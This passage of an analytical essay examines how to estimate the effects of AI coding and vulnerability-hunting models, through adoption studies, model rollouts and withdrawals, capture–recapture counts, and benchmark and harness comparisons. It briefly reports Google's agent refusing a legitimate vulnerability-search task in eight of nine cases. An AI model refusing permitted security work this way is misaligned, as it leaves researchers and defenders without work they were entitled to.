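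### How the estimator changes one company's result

At the company, developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which almost exactly met the target. How much of that came from AI depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Pull requests, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, no controls | 2.09 times |
| Adoption plus accumulated use, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 times |
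| Adoption as a single step | 1.42 times |
| The same, comparing only developers in the same month | 1.22 times |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 1.18 times, not significant |
| Imputation estimator | 1.14 times, borderline |

The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, like the imputation estimator, compares adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted. He et al. prefer an estimate of 1.46 and argue that these two estimators understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as a calendar-time effect. The objection is reasonable, but the preferred figure counts the gain from accumulated AI use as an effect, and developers who ship more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written lines. An effect between 1.14 and 1.46 seems better supported than a doubling.

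The study also tested whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which counts against that explanation. However, counting pull requests per developer misses the added strain on review. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

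### Adopting a tool and replacing a model

All four studies estimate the effect of adopting a tool, compared with whatever the developers used before, rather than the effect of using one model instead of another. Cursor lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the data don't show which they chose. Nearly half of the Cursor adopters, 382 of 806, may have used other AI tools as well, so the period before they adopted Cursor can't be assumed to be free of AI.

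Separate estimates for each tool don't solve this. Larsen and Moghaddam report that smell density fell by 13.5% in 15 projects using Cursor, 5.1% in 44 using Claude Code and 4.0% in 14 using Copilot. Each estimate compares one tool's users with the controls, and different kinds of project adopted each tool. Smell density may also have fallen more with Cursor just because its users added more code.

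Project setup can matter as much as the choice of tool. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) returns to the repositories where an agent was the first AI tool and splits them by whether they contained files that tell AI tools how to work on the project. Complexity rose by 27% in repositories with such files and 53% in those without. Careful teams may both write these files and keep their code simple, so the paper presents the result as a hypothesis. Still, a gap of that size between two agents could come entirely from how their users configured them.

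To compare models P and Q, an analyst needs projects that switch from P to Q at different times, others that stay on P, and a harness that doesn't change with the switch. Vendors make this difficult by releasing a new model to everyone on the same day. The company study instead estimated whether AI users' lead over non-users grew after each of three Anthropic releases. The estimated extra gain was 17% after Sonnet 4.5, −1% after Opus 4.5 and −22% after Opus 4.6, none of them significant. The same estimate for a fake release date in August 2025 was 9%. By the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, and the company's logs did not record who used which model. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the newer models helped.

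### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Vendors sometimes give a model to some organisations before others, which avoids the problem of a single release date. When Project Glasswing began, roughly 50 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Both are before-and-after comparisons. Nobody seems to have published a difference-in-differences analysis of the programme.

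Such an analysis would need a matched set of organisations outside the programme, at least a year of monthly counts for both groups under the same rule, and the date when each partner began searching with the model. Partners such as Microsoft and Oracle have large security teams that might have expanded their AI searches in 2026 whichever models they could get. The comparison group would therefore have to include companies with similar teams and plans, but such companies are few and were often partners themselves.

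Partners may also change their behaviour before the model arrives. A partner that expects a better model next month may put off a search, which lowers its earlier count and exaggerates the jump. Or it may build a harness in advance, as Mozilla did with Opus 4.6. Leaving out the month or two before access reduces the first problem, and He et al. omitted the month before adoption from their Cursor check for a similar reason. But this doesn't help when a harness reaches full scale in the same month the model arrives.

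The date of an offer can also differ from the date of exposure. Stenberg explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he accepted an offer of access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, and signed a contract. Weeks passed without access, and eventually someone else ran the scan for him. An analyst who dated curl's exposure from the offer would wrongly count those weeks as weeks with the model.

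But if such delays had nothing to do with the state of each project's code, projects still waiting could serve as controls for those already scanned. An analyst could also compare projects that received an offer with similar projects that didn't, then correct for offers that didn't lead to a scan. Suppose monthly fixes rise by 2 more in projects with an offer than in those without, but only 40% of the offers lead to a scan in that period. If an offer has no effect without a scan, scanning raised monthly fixes by an average of 2/0.4, or 5, in the scanned projects. Alpha-Omega or Anthropic would have to publish the dates of all offers and scans, including scans that found nothing.

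Projects outside the programme are not a clean control group. Anthropic used the same model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that Alpha-Omega had also run Mythos-based scans on two Apache projects, and notes that anyone can now point a capable model at a codebase. If a share c of the control projects is exposed too, and the model has the same effect there, the method recovers only part of the true effect:

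estimate = (1 − c) × true effect

In the opening example, the estimate was 8. If a quarter of the control projects had been using the model undetected, the true effect would be 8/0.75, or about 10.7. Larsen and Moghaddam applied this correction when they found traces of AI tools in 8.9% of their controls. If the control projects use a different model, the estimate becomes the advantage of Mythos Preview over that model. This is closer to what a model comparison should measure, but few projects record which model they used.

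Shared code can bias the estimate in either direction. When a partner fixes a flaw in a library, an unexposed project that includes the library may publish a fix too, which raises its count, or may have one fewer flaw left to find, which lowers it. Grouping projects that share a lot of code, and treating the whole group as exposed when any member is, would reduce this problem.

The control group also shrank. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access through the company's code scanner, Claude Security, along with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Some of those credits pay for patching, so fixes could rise in projects where no model found anything new. A study of the original programme would do best to stop before August and count flaws by discovery date.

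### The October 2026 scanner

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, the service that sent reports to curl and radare2, opened to applications on October 8, 2026. It may allow a better comparison than Glasswing, because maintainers apply through a public pull request and then wait. pancake applied for radare2 right after the announcement and received the 372 reports two weeks later. A project that has applied but has no reports yet is a natural control for one that has just received them, since the maintainers of both wanted a scan.

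Comparing enrolled projects with all others would be much less reliable. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service favours established, security-critical projects and is built for those that can already keep up with serious reports. New projects do not usually qualify. Enrolled projects therefore tend to have maintainers with time to fix things, and their number of fixes might have risen faster than average even without a scan.

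Comparing only applicants leaves a few problems. The most eager maintainers probably applied first, and they may have been running other tools at the same time. pancake had already cleared the bugs that OpenAI's tool found, and curl had just finished its audit with AISLE. If a maintainer stops using another tool once the scanner's reports arrive, total findings rise by less than the number the scanner found. That change is the right measure of what the service adds for a maintainer, but it understates what the scanner can find.

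The scanner also changed how quickly reports arrive. Enrolled projects get them without human review, while findings for other projects may wait months for a reviewer. Even if the same model searched both groups equally well, the enrolled projects would show a surge of reports and fixes in the first weeks. An analyst would have to date each flaw by when the model found it, which is difficult with Anthropic's public ledger. Its cards used to show when a finding was reported to a tracker, but later versions show when it was "discovered or logged", which Anthropic notes can be earlier. Mixing the two versions could place some findings on the wrong side of the exposure date.

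New European duties to report vulnerabilities also took effect on September 11, just before the launch (TNW, August 2026). They may have raised reporting most in projects that companies in Europe depend on, and the scanner accepts the same kind of project. Nobody appears to have analysed the scanner's rollout this way yet, and by early December it had produced less than two months of data. Separating the model's effect from the harness's would also require Anthropic to disclose which model ran each scan and when it changed the scanner.

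### The withdrawal of June 2026

Projects can also lose access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No project lost access because of its bugs or its maintainers' plans, so this case avoids the selection problem in the other two.

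The return of the models provides a second test. Suppose an analyst follows two groups of projects for 19 days before the withdrawal, the 19 days of the withdrawal and 19 days after it, and counts valid flaws by discovery date. The numbers are invented:

| Projects that had been using | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The withdrawn models | 60 | 35 | 58 |
| Other models | 40 | 38 | 41 |

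loss of the models = (35 − 60) − (38 − 40) = −23

return of the models = (58 − 35) − (41 − 38) = +20

A new security team or a seasonal lull might explain one of these changes. To explain both, its effect would have to start around June 12 and reverse around July 1.

The withdrawal also comes closer than any adoption study to comparing one model with another, because many users would have switched to the next best model they could get, often in the same harness. The estimate for these users is the withdrawn model's advantage over its replacement, while for users who stopped searching it is the effect of having a model at all. An analyst would need usage logs to separate the two groups. Those logs would also show whether the withdrawal applied to Glasswing partners and to Anthropic's own scans.

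Postponed work is probably the largest threat to these estimates. A flaw that nobody found in June could still be found in July, and users may have saved their hardest targets until the better model came back. Either effect would lower the count during the withdrawal and raise it afterwards, making both estimates too large. Following the projects for several more months would show whether the later surge only made up for the gap.

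Reporting lags could hide the effect altogether. By late May, curl's maintainers had confirmed many of the CVEs in their June release. Because of their July break, a count of curl's reports would fall sharply just when the models returned. Lawfare's article also reports that OpenAI at first limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If that restriction overlapped with the withdrawal, users of OpenAI's models would be a poor control group.

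Nineteen days is also a short time for counting vulnerabilities. A project that normally finds three a month would expect about two in that time, so an effect could only be detected across a large pool of projects. Coding agents produce much more data. With a daily sample like Hua's, but from May to July, researchers could follow the same developers through the loss and return of a model. No one seems to have published that analysis, or a similar one using vulnerability reports.

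### Agreement with randomised experiments

A good way to test an observational method is to apply it where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. Robert LaLonde did this in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). A US job-training programme had randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, and the experiment showed that training raised men's yearly earnings by about $900. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time, including difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely, and many were far from the experimental result.

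Some later checks were more encouraging. In *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999), Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores on part of the same data and came within a few hundred dollars of the experimental estimate. In *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005), Smith and Todd found that this success depended heavily on which participants and variables the analyst included. Combining matching with difference-in-differences worked better than matching alone, because it removed differences between the groups that stayed constant over time, such as where people lived.

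More data does not guarantee that observational estimates will match experimental results more closely. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon and colleagues, 2019) compared observational estimates with 15 randomised advertising experiments. The study used large samples and detailed user information from Facebook, but in half of the experiments the estimates were still off by a factor of about three. Such methods have no single success rate, because the result depends on how people came to receive the treatment.

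For AI coding tools, experimental and observational estimates can be compared only loosely. The Cursor and company studies cite earlier randomised experiments in which developers finished set tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and field experiments at companies that found gains of 22% to 36%. Observational estimates for similar tools were mostly lower. Python packages had 17.8% more releases after Copilot became available, and a study of Copilot's own records found 6.5% more accepted pull requests. At Microsoft, however, engineers opened about 40% more pull requests than otherwise expected in their heaviest weeks of AI use, though people may use AI more because they are busy.

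The two sets of estimates also measure different outcomes, so the difference between them can't be read as bias. Developers who finish an assigned task a third faster won't necessarily ship a third more releases. Estimates within each set disagree as well. A randomised trial of early-2025 tools, mainly Cursor, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, and the Cursor adoption study found no significant lasting change in commits. Both results contradict developers' reports of tenfold gains, but the two studies involve different people and measures, so neither validates the other.

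None of these is a test like LaLonde's, with a randomised and an observational estimate for the same tool, people, period and outcome. The scanner's waiting list could provide one for vulnerability search with little extra work. If Anthropic approved a batch of projects and scanned them in random order, comparing the first half with the second before the second was scanned would give an experimental estimate of the scanner's effect. An analyst could then estimate the same effect by difference-in-differences, using similar projects that never applied as the comparison group, and see how far the two estimates differ.

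## Experiments that hold code and harness fixed and change the model

Randomising a waiting list requires the vendor's cooperation, but a simpler experiment requires only access to several models. Each model searches the same frozen copy of some code, with the same harness and the same reviewers. No model is then left with fewer flaws to find because of an earlier search, and none benefits from a better harness or a looser counting rule. Those confounders were among the main problems with the Firefox and curl comparisons, so a re-run of this kind is the natural check on a claim from the field.

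Experiments that change only the model estimate how models differ under one shared harness, not how they differ when each uses its best harness. In the coding tests by Li and colleagues, the ranking of Claude and GPT reversed when the harness changed, and the same could happen in a bug hunt.

Researchers also have to choose between testing models on old code with known flaws and testing them on current code. Most take an old version of a program and score each model against a list of the flaws that have since been fixed. That list leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, which are the ones that matter on a live target, and information about the fixes may be in a model's training data. Using current code avoids both problems, but someone has to check every report, and the number of flaws that every model missed remains unknown.

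### Echo's search of three projects

Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws in two Java libraries and a JavaScript package. Each model had the same harness, code version and validation process. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems in code an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

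Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the projects, and GLM-5.3 found issues that both others missed. The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not count it as a vulnerability because the project's documentation describes the behaviour. Echo's own tests indicated that the severity was low. In a field report, where the model often filters its own findings, such differences change the count even when two models find the same issue.

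Echo held the harness fixed but not the spending. The search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so one Mythos search cost as much as about 14 GLM-5.3 searches.

The headline of IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the agreement at 1 in 121, and Echo concludes that a defender using one model may never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. The overlap alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose the code contained 288 flaws and one model searched it three times, with a one-in-six chance of finding each flaw on each run:

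| Found in | Echo's three models | One model run three times (calculated average) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 100 | 100 |
| Two searches | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 1.3 |

So Echo's result could reflect differences between the three models or just variation between runs. Mitchell doesn't mention any repeat runs, and Echo would need at least two per model to check whether runs of the same model share more issues than runs of different models.

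### How many flaws did all three models miss?

A frozen copy lets the analyst see which flaws several searches found, and that overlap gives an estimate of the total. The method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose model P finds 60 flaws and model Q finds 40, with 24 found by both. Q found 24 of P's 60, or 40%. If Q also found 40% of all the flaws, then its 40 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is 100.

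For three or more searches, the statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that uses the number of flaws found exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂. With t searches,

flaws missed = ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

If most issues turn up only once, many others have probably been missed. For Echo, the formula gives (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 167 missed issues, which brings the total to 288 when added to the 121 found. The 95% interval is roughly 210 to 420, accounting only for chance.

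By this estimate, the three models together found 42% of the issues, and each found about 17% on average. If so, a short list of issues from a single scan would be poor evidence that a project is clean.

The formula is exact, apart from chance, if every flaw is equally easy to find and the searches are independent. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and when all the models find the same easy ones, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. In the earlier curl example, two systems each found 90% of 50 easy flaws and 30% of 50 hard ones. Each would find 60 flaws, and 45 of these would be on both lists. The two-search formula then gives 60 × 60/45, or 80 flaws instead of 100.

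Pooling projects can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose two projects have 100 flaws each. P finds 60 in the first and 20 in the second, while Q finds 20 and 60. In each project, about 12 flaws are found by both models, and the formula correctly gives 100. When the projects are pooled, each model has 80 finds, 24 of them shared, and the formula gives 267 instead of 200. Echo's projects may have had this problem, since different models led on different projects and Mitchell doesn't report the overlap for each one.

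Mistakes in checking also matter, because they mostly inflate the count of flaws found only once. If 20 of Echo's 100 single finds were false positives, the estimate would fall from 288 to 208. If instead ten of the 100 were really five flaws that two models had described differently, it would fall to 224. Even a perfect estimate would cover only flaws that models like these can find in this harness.

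### One model, several runs

PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, reports that the security company Aikido tested ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. A run can miss a flaw because of the path it takes through the code, while another that starts elsewhere finds it.

If a model finds a flaw with probability d on each run, and the runs are independent, r runs will find it with probability

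1 − (1 − d)ʳ

When d is 30%, at least one of three runs finds the flaw 66% of the time. Extra runs make no difference when d is 0 or 100%, so Aikido's improvement implies that many of the flaws had a d in between, where whether a single run finds the flaw depends partly on chance.

That luck can easily make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose both have a 30% chance of finding each of 32 flaws. Both will average 9.6, but if each runs once, their scores will differ by five or more over a fifth of the time. Luck matters more when a search finds few flaws. A search that finds two vulnerabilities on average will find one or none about 40% of the time, so even a perfectly controlled repeat of curl's May scan could have returned a noticeably different number. Luck matters much less for Mozilla's count of 271, which came from many parallel searches.

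Small numbers of attempts have the same problem. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* tested attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web shop and gave each model 100 attempts at each challenge, because over ten attempts a 10% success rate and a 30% success rate differ by only two successes. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 60 attempts per model. On a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* rightly treats this result as very uncertain.

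Overlap can be low even when the model is the same. PentesterLab also describes an experiment in which Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects with a group of agents that shared a forum, and compared it with agents working independently on assigned parts of the code. The two approaches had surprisingly few findings in common.

### Rankings that change with the code

Models do seem to have different strengths, though the evidence comes from less tidy tests than Echo's. Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, compared models on a financial dashboard and a voting application:

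| Model | Findings in the dashboard | Findings in the voting application |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 26 |

GLM-5 reported six more findings than Claude on the first target and seven fewer on the second. Nohl suggests that GLM-5 is better at code that runs in a browser. But the findings are unconfirmed, and the smaller models got more detailed prompts, so the reversal could come from the prompts or from how freely each model reports doubtful cases. On another target, a flaw that Mythos had made famous, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* found that Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded in the conditions where the other failed.

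The type of flaw matters as well. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested only one type, in which users of a web application can reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Mythos came fifth of 17 configurations on precision, the share of its reports that were real, and 15th on recall, the share of known flaws it found. Claude Opus 5 found 2.75 times as many known flaws as Mythos. Yet in Anthropic's tests, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Opus 5. Part of this gap may come from the harness, because Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's harness and could not separate the model's effect from the harness's.

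Precision and recall can also rank models in opposite orders. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest precision of 11 configurations, 88.9%, and the lowest recall, 6.7%. A maintainer who praises a scan for raising few false alarms is reporting precision, while a headline count of vulnerabilities found depends mostly on recall, so that praise and a low count could describe the same model.

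One project's count therefore can't establish a general ranking of the models. If P finds more than Q in curl, P was the better choice for that version of curl on that run. To generalize, an evaluator would need several runs on each of many projects chosen to represent the code of interest.

### Test sets built from one model's finds

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, tests whether other models can find what Mythos found. Its author took nine flaws that Anthropic credits Mythos with finding, restored the code from before each fix, and told each model which file to examine but not what to look for. Each model had one run per flaw. GPT-5.5, MiMo and the small open-weight Gemma 4 each found 4 of the 9, the most of any model. GPT-5.5 Pro found 2 of the 4 it tried, a higher percentage, but it used up its $100 budget before reaching the other five.

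Mythos scored 9 of 9 only because the author chose flaws it had already found, so comparing that score with 4 of 9 is misleading. Suppose models P and Q are equally good, and each has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw on a run. P searches code with 100 flaws and finds 20, and an evaluator turns those 20 into a test. P gets credit for all 20, but on a new run either model would find about four of them.

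We don't know how many of the nine flaws Mythos would find on a fresh run under the same conditions. Mythos may also have had far more attempts the first time, since Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone took about a thousand runs. Gemma 4's score suggests how much extra attempts can help. Its server kept crashing, so it had repeat runs, during which it found a hard flaw that only Opus had found before.

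Other details could have moved the scores in either direction. The author excluded flaws that Opus 4.7 could not recognise even when pointed at them. Claude models ran in Claude Code and the rest in a simple harness, although full agents did not help the other models in earlier trials. Google's own agent refused the task in eight of nine cases, so the author tested Gemini directly. A refusal should count as a failure if the estimand is what a user will get from the product, but it is not evidence of whether the model could have found the flaw.

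A fairer test set would come from flaws that none of the tested models supplied. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, used 15 flaws in Fider, an open-source feedback application, that two other companies' AI systems had reported and the maintainers had fixed. They ran eight models in the harness of their own company, Hacktron:

| Model | Flaws found, of 15 |
|---|---|
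| GPT-5.5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 |

The test may still favour whichever models the other two companies used, and 15 flaws from one application are too few to reliably rank models that sit next to each other in the table. Opus 4.8 scored low, behind an older and cheaper Anthropic model. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that its safeguards interfered, or that extra reasoning led it to drop real findings. Opus 4.8 also did worse than an older model in Semgrep's test, with a recall of 14.3% compared with 23.5% for Opus 4.7. A newer model can evidently do worse than its predecessor at finding some web flaws, whatever its general ability.

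### Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic has compared the two models from the Firefox case directly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the collaboration that led to the best-known test. In this test, the models try to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and Mozilla fixed in version 148. The test setting omits the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

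Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes 50 groups of crashes with five trials each, or 250 trials. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. Two other tests of the same models give much smaller ratios:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description, one attempt each (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Causing crashes of the two mildest grades, from about 7,000 starting points | 150 to 275 | 595 | 2.2 to 4.0 |
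| Exploiting known Firefox flaws, 250 trials | 2 | 181 | 90 |

The second row comes from Carlini and colleagues, who ran each model once from each starting point in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 has a range because they don't make clear whether its roughly 100 crashes of the second grade are also among the 150 to 175 of the first.

Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the missing Firefox comparison because the models had to find the problems themselves. Its ratio of 2.2 to 4.0 agrees fairly well with the factor of three or four estimated from Mozilla's public numbers, and is far below twelve. The evidence is still indirect because many crashes are not vulnerabilities and Mozilla used a different harness.

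The ratio of 90 depends heavily on two flaws. Almost every successful trial used this same pair, whichever crash the model started from, so the 250 trials were much less varied than they sound. When Anthropic repeated the test without the pair, full successes by Mythos Preview fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to the transcription of the charts in *Firefox 147*. Mythos Preview still clearly led Opus 4.6, which had almost none.

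Removing the two flaws also reversed the order of the two older models. With partial successes counted, Opus 4.6 scored 15.2% on the full set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.4%, but on the reduced set Opus scored 7.6% and Sonnet 12.0%. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had wasted its effort on the two flaws, which it recognised as promising but could not exploit. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly.

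### Published fixes in the training data

Models sometimes draw on published solutions. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, in a few cases it referred to published accounts of how to exploit them.

Both *Will It Mythos?* and Pedhapati and colleagues avoided the problem by using only flaws fixed after a model's training cutoff. This works less well as a test ages. A flaw fixed in May 2026 is safe to use with a model whose training data ends in April, but not with one trained in the autumn. Reusing the test then gives newer models an advantage that looks like progress. Anthropic was still using its Firefox 147 test for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, months after the fixes came out.

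An evaluator can check whether memory explains the newer model's lead by splitting the flaws by the date they were fixed. If the lead is much larger on flaws fixed before the newer model's training cutoff than on those fixed after it, memory is a likely reason. The older model's scores on the same two groups show whether one group is easier.

Models can also look up answers during the test. Pedhapati and colleagues prevented this by cutting off internet access. In *Will It Mythos?* the models had a network connection and could have searched for the CVEs, although the author saw no sign that they did.

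Keeping a benchmark secret gives stronger protection against memorisation. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* withholds the repository, the version and all 231 known findings. Its best run found 30.7% of them, and 20 of 25 runs found less than 20%, whereas a model that had memorised the fixes would find nearly all. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the findings are real or the selection is fair. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also builds private tests. On CAISI's own software-engineering benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6.

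### Who runs the tests

Nearly all these experiments come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Echo sells software supply-chain security and, according to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*, argues that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. Its study suits that argument, since every model missed most issues and many severity ratings were wrong. Anthropic sells Mythos, and Aikido sells a security product built around a harness. In *Move over, Mythos*, published on Aikido's site, Durnas argues that the harness matters more than the model. Hacktron tested its own harness and would save money if cheaper models worked well in it.

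A company that publishes its own experiment chooses the code, the harness and the settings, and can withhold a result it dislikes. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but findings that go against its interest deserve more weight. One example is Anthropic's disclosure that two flaws accounted for almost all its Firefox successes.

Government testers have less at stake commercially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives each model ten runs at a simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and publishes both the average and the range of results. The same token limit can still mean different costs, since Point Estimate puts GPT-5.5's price per token at about a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's. The test also measures how far a model gets through a network with planted weaknesses, which takes different skills from finding unknown flaws in source code.

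## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness, budget or access

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed an old flaw in OpenBSD in all eight of one company's attempts and found it in all three of another's. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three successes among the eleven attempts would all fall in the second company's runs only once in 165 times. The gap was therefore probably due to something other than the model or luck. Experiments that keep the model the same and change another factor show how large such effects can be, and so which confounders matter most in field reports.

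### Three attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's finds

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it showcased the OpenBSD flaw and one in another operating system, FreeBSD. The FreeBSD flaw is fairly simple. The code copies up to 400 bytes from the network into a 96-byte space without checking the length. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on comparisons that go wrong when two numbers are about two billion apart.

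Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes AISLE's attempt to reproduce both finds. AISLE gave eight models, mostly small and cheap, only the function (a named block of code) that contained each flaw. The prompts included some background and often a hint, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

A reader in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that finding a bug in a million lines of code is a different task from finding it in three lines. A second weakness, also raised in the thread, is false positives. Six of the models detected the FreeBSD flaw in all 18 of their repeat runs, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired function.

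Semgrep gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times per flaw. It concluded that no model correctly identified either flaw. It then repeated the test, giving the models only the vulnerable function.

The successful runs with Opus 4.6 come from Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc also started from the whole file, but had the model divide it into chunks and then gave each chunk to a separate agent. In the FreeBSD example it published, the model's plan had 42 chunks, and chunk 30 was the vulnerable function.

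The table compares the two models that both companies tested. A Semgrep run counts as a success here if the main finding was in the right function and the model explained at least part of the flaw. Vidoc counted runs as successes if they reached the same root cause as Anthropic or an equivalent one.

| Model and flaw | Semgrep, whole file | Semgrep, function only | Vidoc, file split into chunks |
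|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Vidoc's results match Semgrep's function-only results in three of the four rows, so narrowing the code probably explains most of the gap with the whole-file test. Vidoc says its staff did not pick the line ranges by hand, so the narrowing came from the harness and not from someone who knew the answer. But Vidoc's staff did choose the file, as Semgrep's did.

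Budget and counting rules also differed. Forty-two agents have 42 chances to report something, and Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms they raised. Semgrep gave full credit only for the main finding. In seven of its eight whole-file runs on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 named the right function, but reported something else first. Counting those runs would raise its score from 0 of 8 to 7 of 8.

The row for GPT-5.4 on OpenBSD is harder to explain. Semgrep divided a complete explanation of that flaw into three parts. Given only the function, Opus 4.6 supplied all three parts in one of eight runs and two parts in the other seven, while GPT-5.4 supplied two parts in six runs and one part in two. If Vidoc required all three parts, Opus did far better in Vidoc's workflow than with the function alone, perhaps because the agents could read other files. If two parts were enough, GPT-5.4 did far worse in that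 workflow. No single standard reconciles the results for both models, so the harnesses must have differed in more than how much code each agent saw, unless chance had a large effect.

The effect of AISLE's hints is also uncertain. DeepSeek R1 is the only model that both AISLE and Semgrep tested on the isolated functions. It found the FreeBSD flaw in every AISLE run of that test. With Semgrep's plainer prompt, it succeeded in at most four of eight runs on the same function, but three of the other runs returned nothing, so the hints may not explain the difference.

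Fort's reply to the objection about isolated code is that a well-designed harness does the isolating. To test this, AISLE built a simple scanner, which Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes. One prompt has a model summarise a file, another has it look for flaws, and several rounds of review then filter the findings. Three models from the earlier FreeBSD test ran three times each on both versions of the whole file:

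| | Function only, one prompt | Whole file, AISLE's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in the vulnerable version | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Did not report it in the repaired version | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The scanner therefore made these models miss the flaw more often but raise fewer false alarms about it. AISLE also ran the scanner with a small OpenAI model on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants and found several real bugs. This answers much of the objection for simple memory errors, but Fort reports no such test on the harder OpenBSD flaw. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security tools, so each has a commercial reason to stress the importance of what surrounds the model.

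### Prompts, code context and filters

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. Models searched one version of a production program whose flaws were not public at the time. All the models ran in DeepSec, an open-source harness, and the same review process checked their findings. A minimal prompt only asked for security vulnerabilities. An engineered prompt added a role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false positives. A third setup added a map of how the program's functions call each other. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

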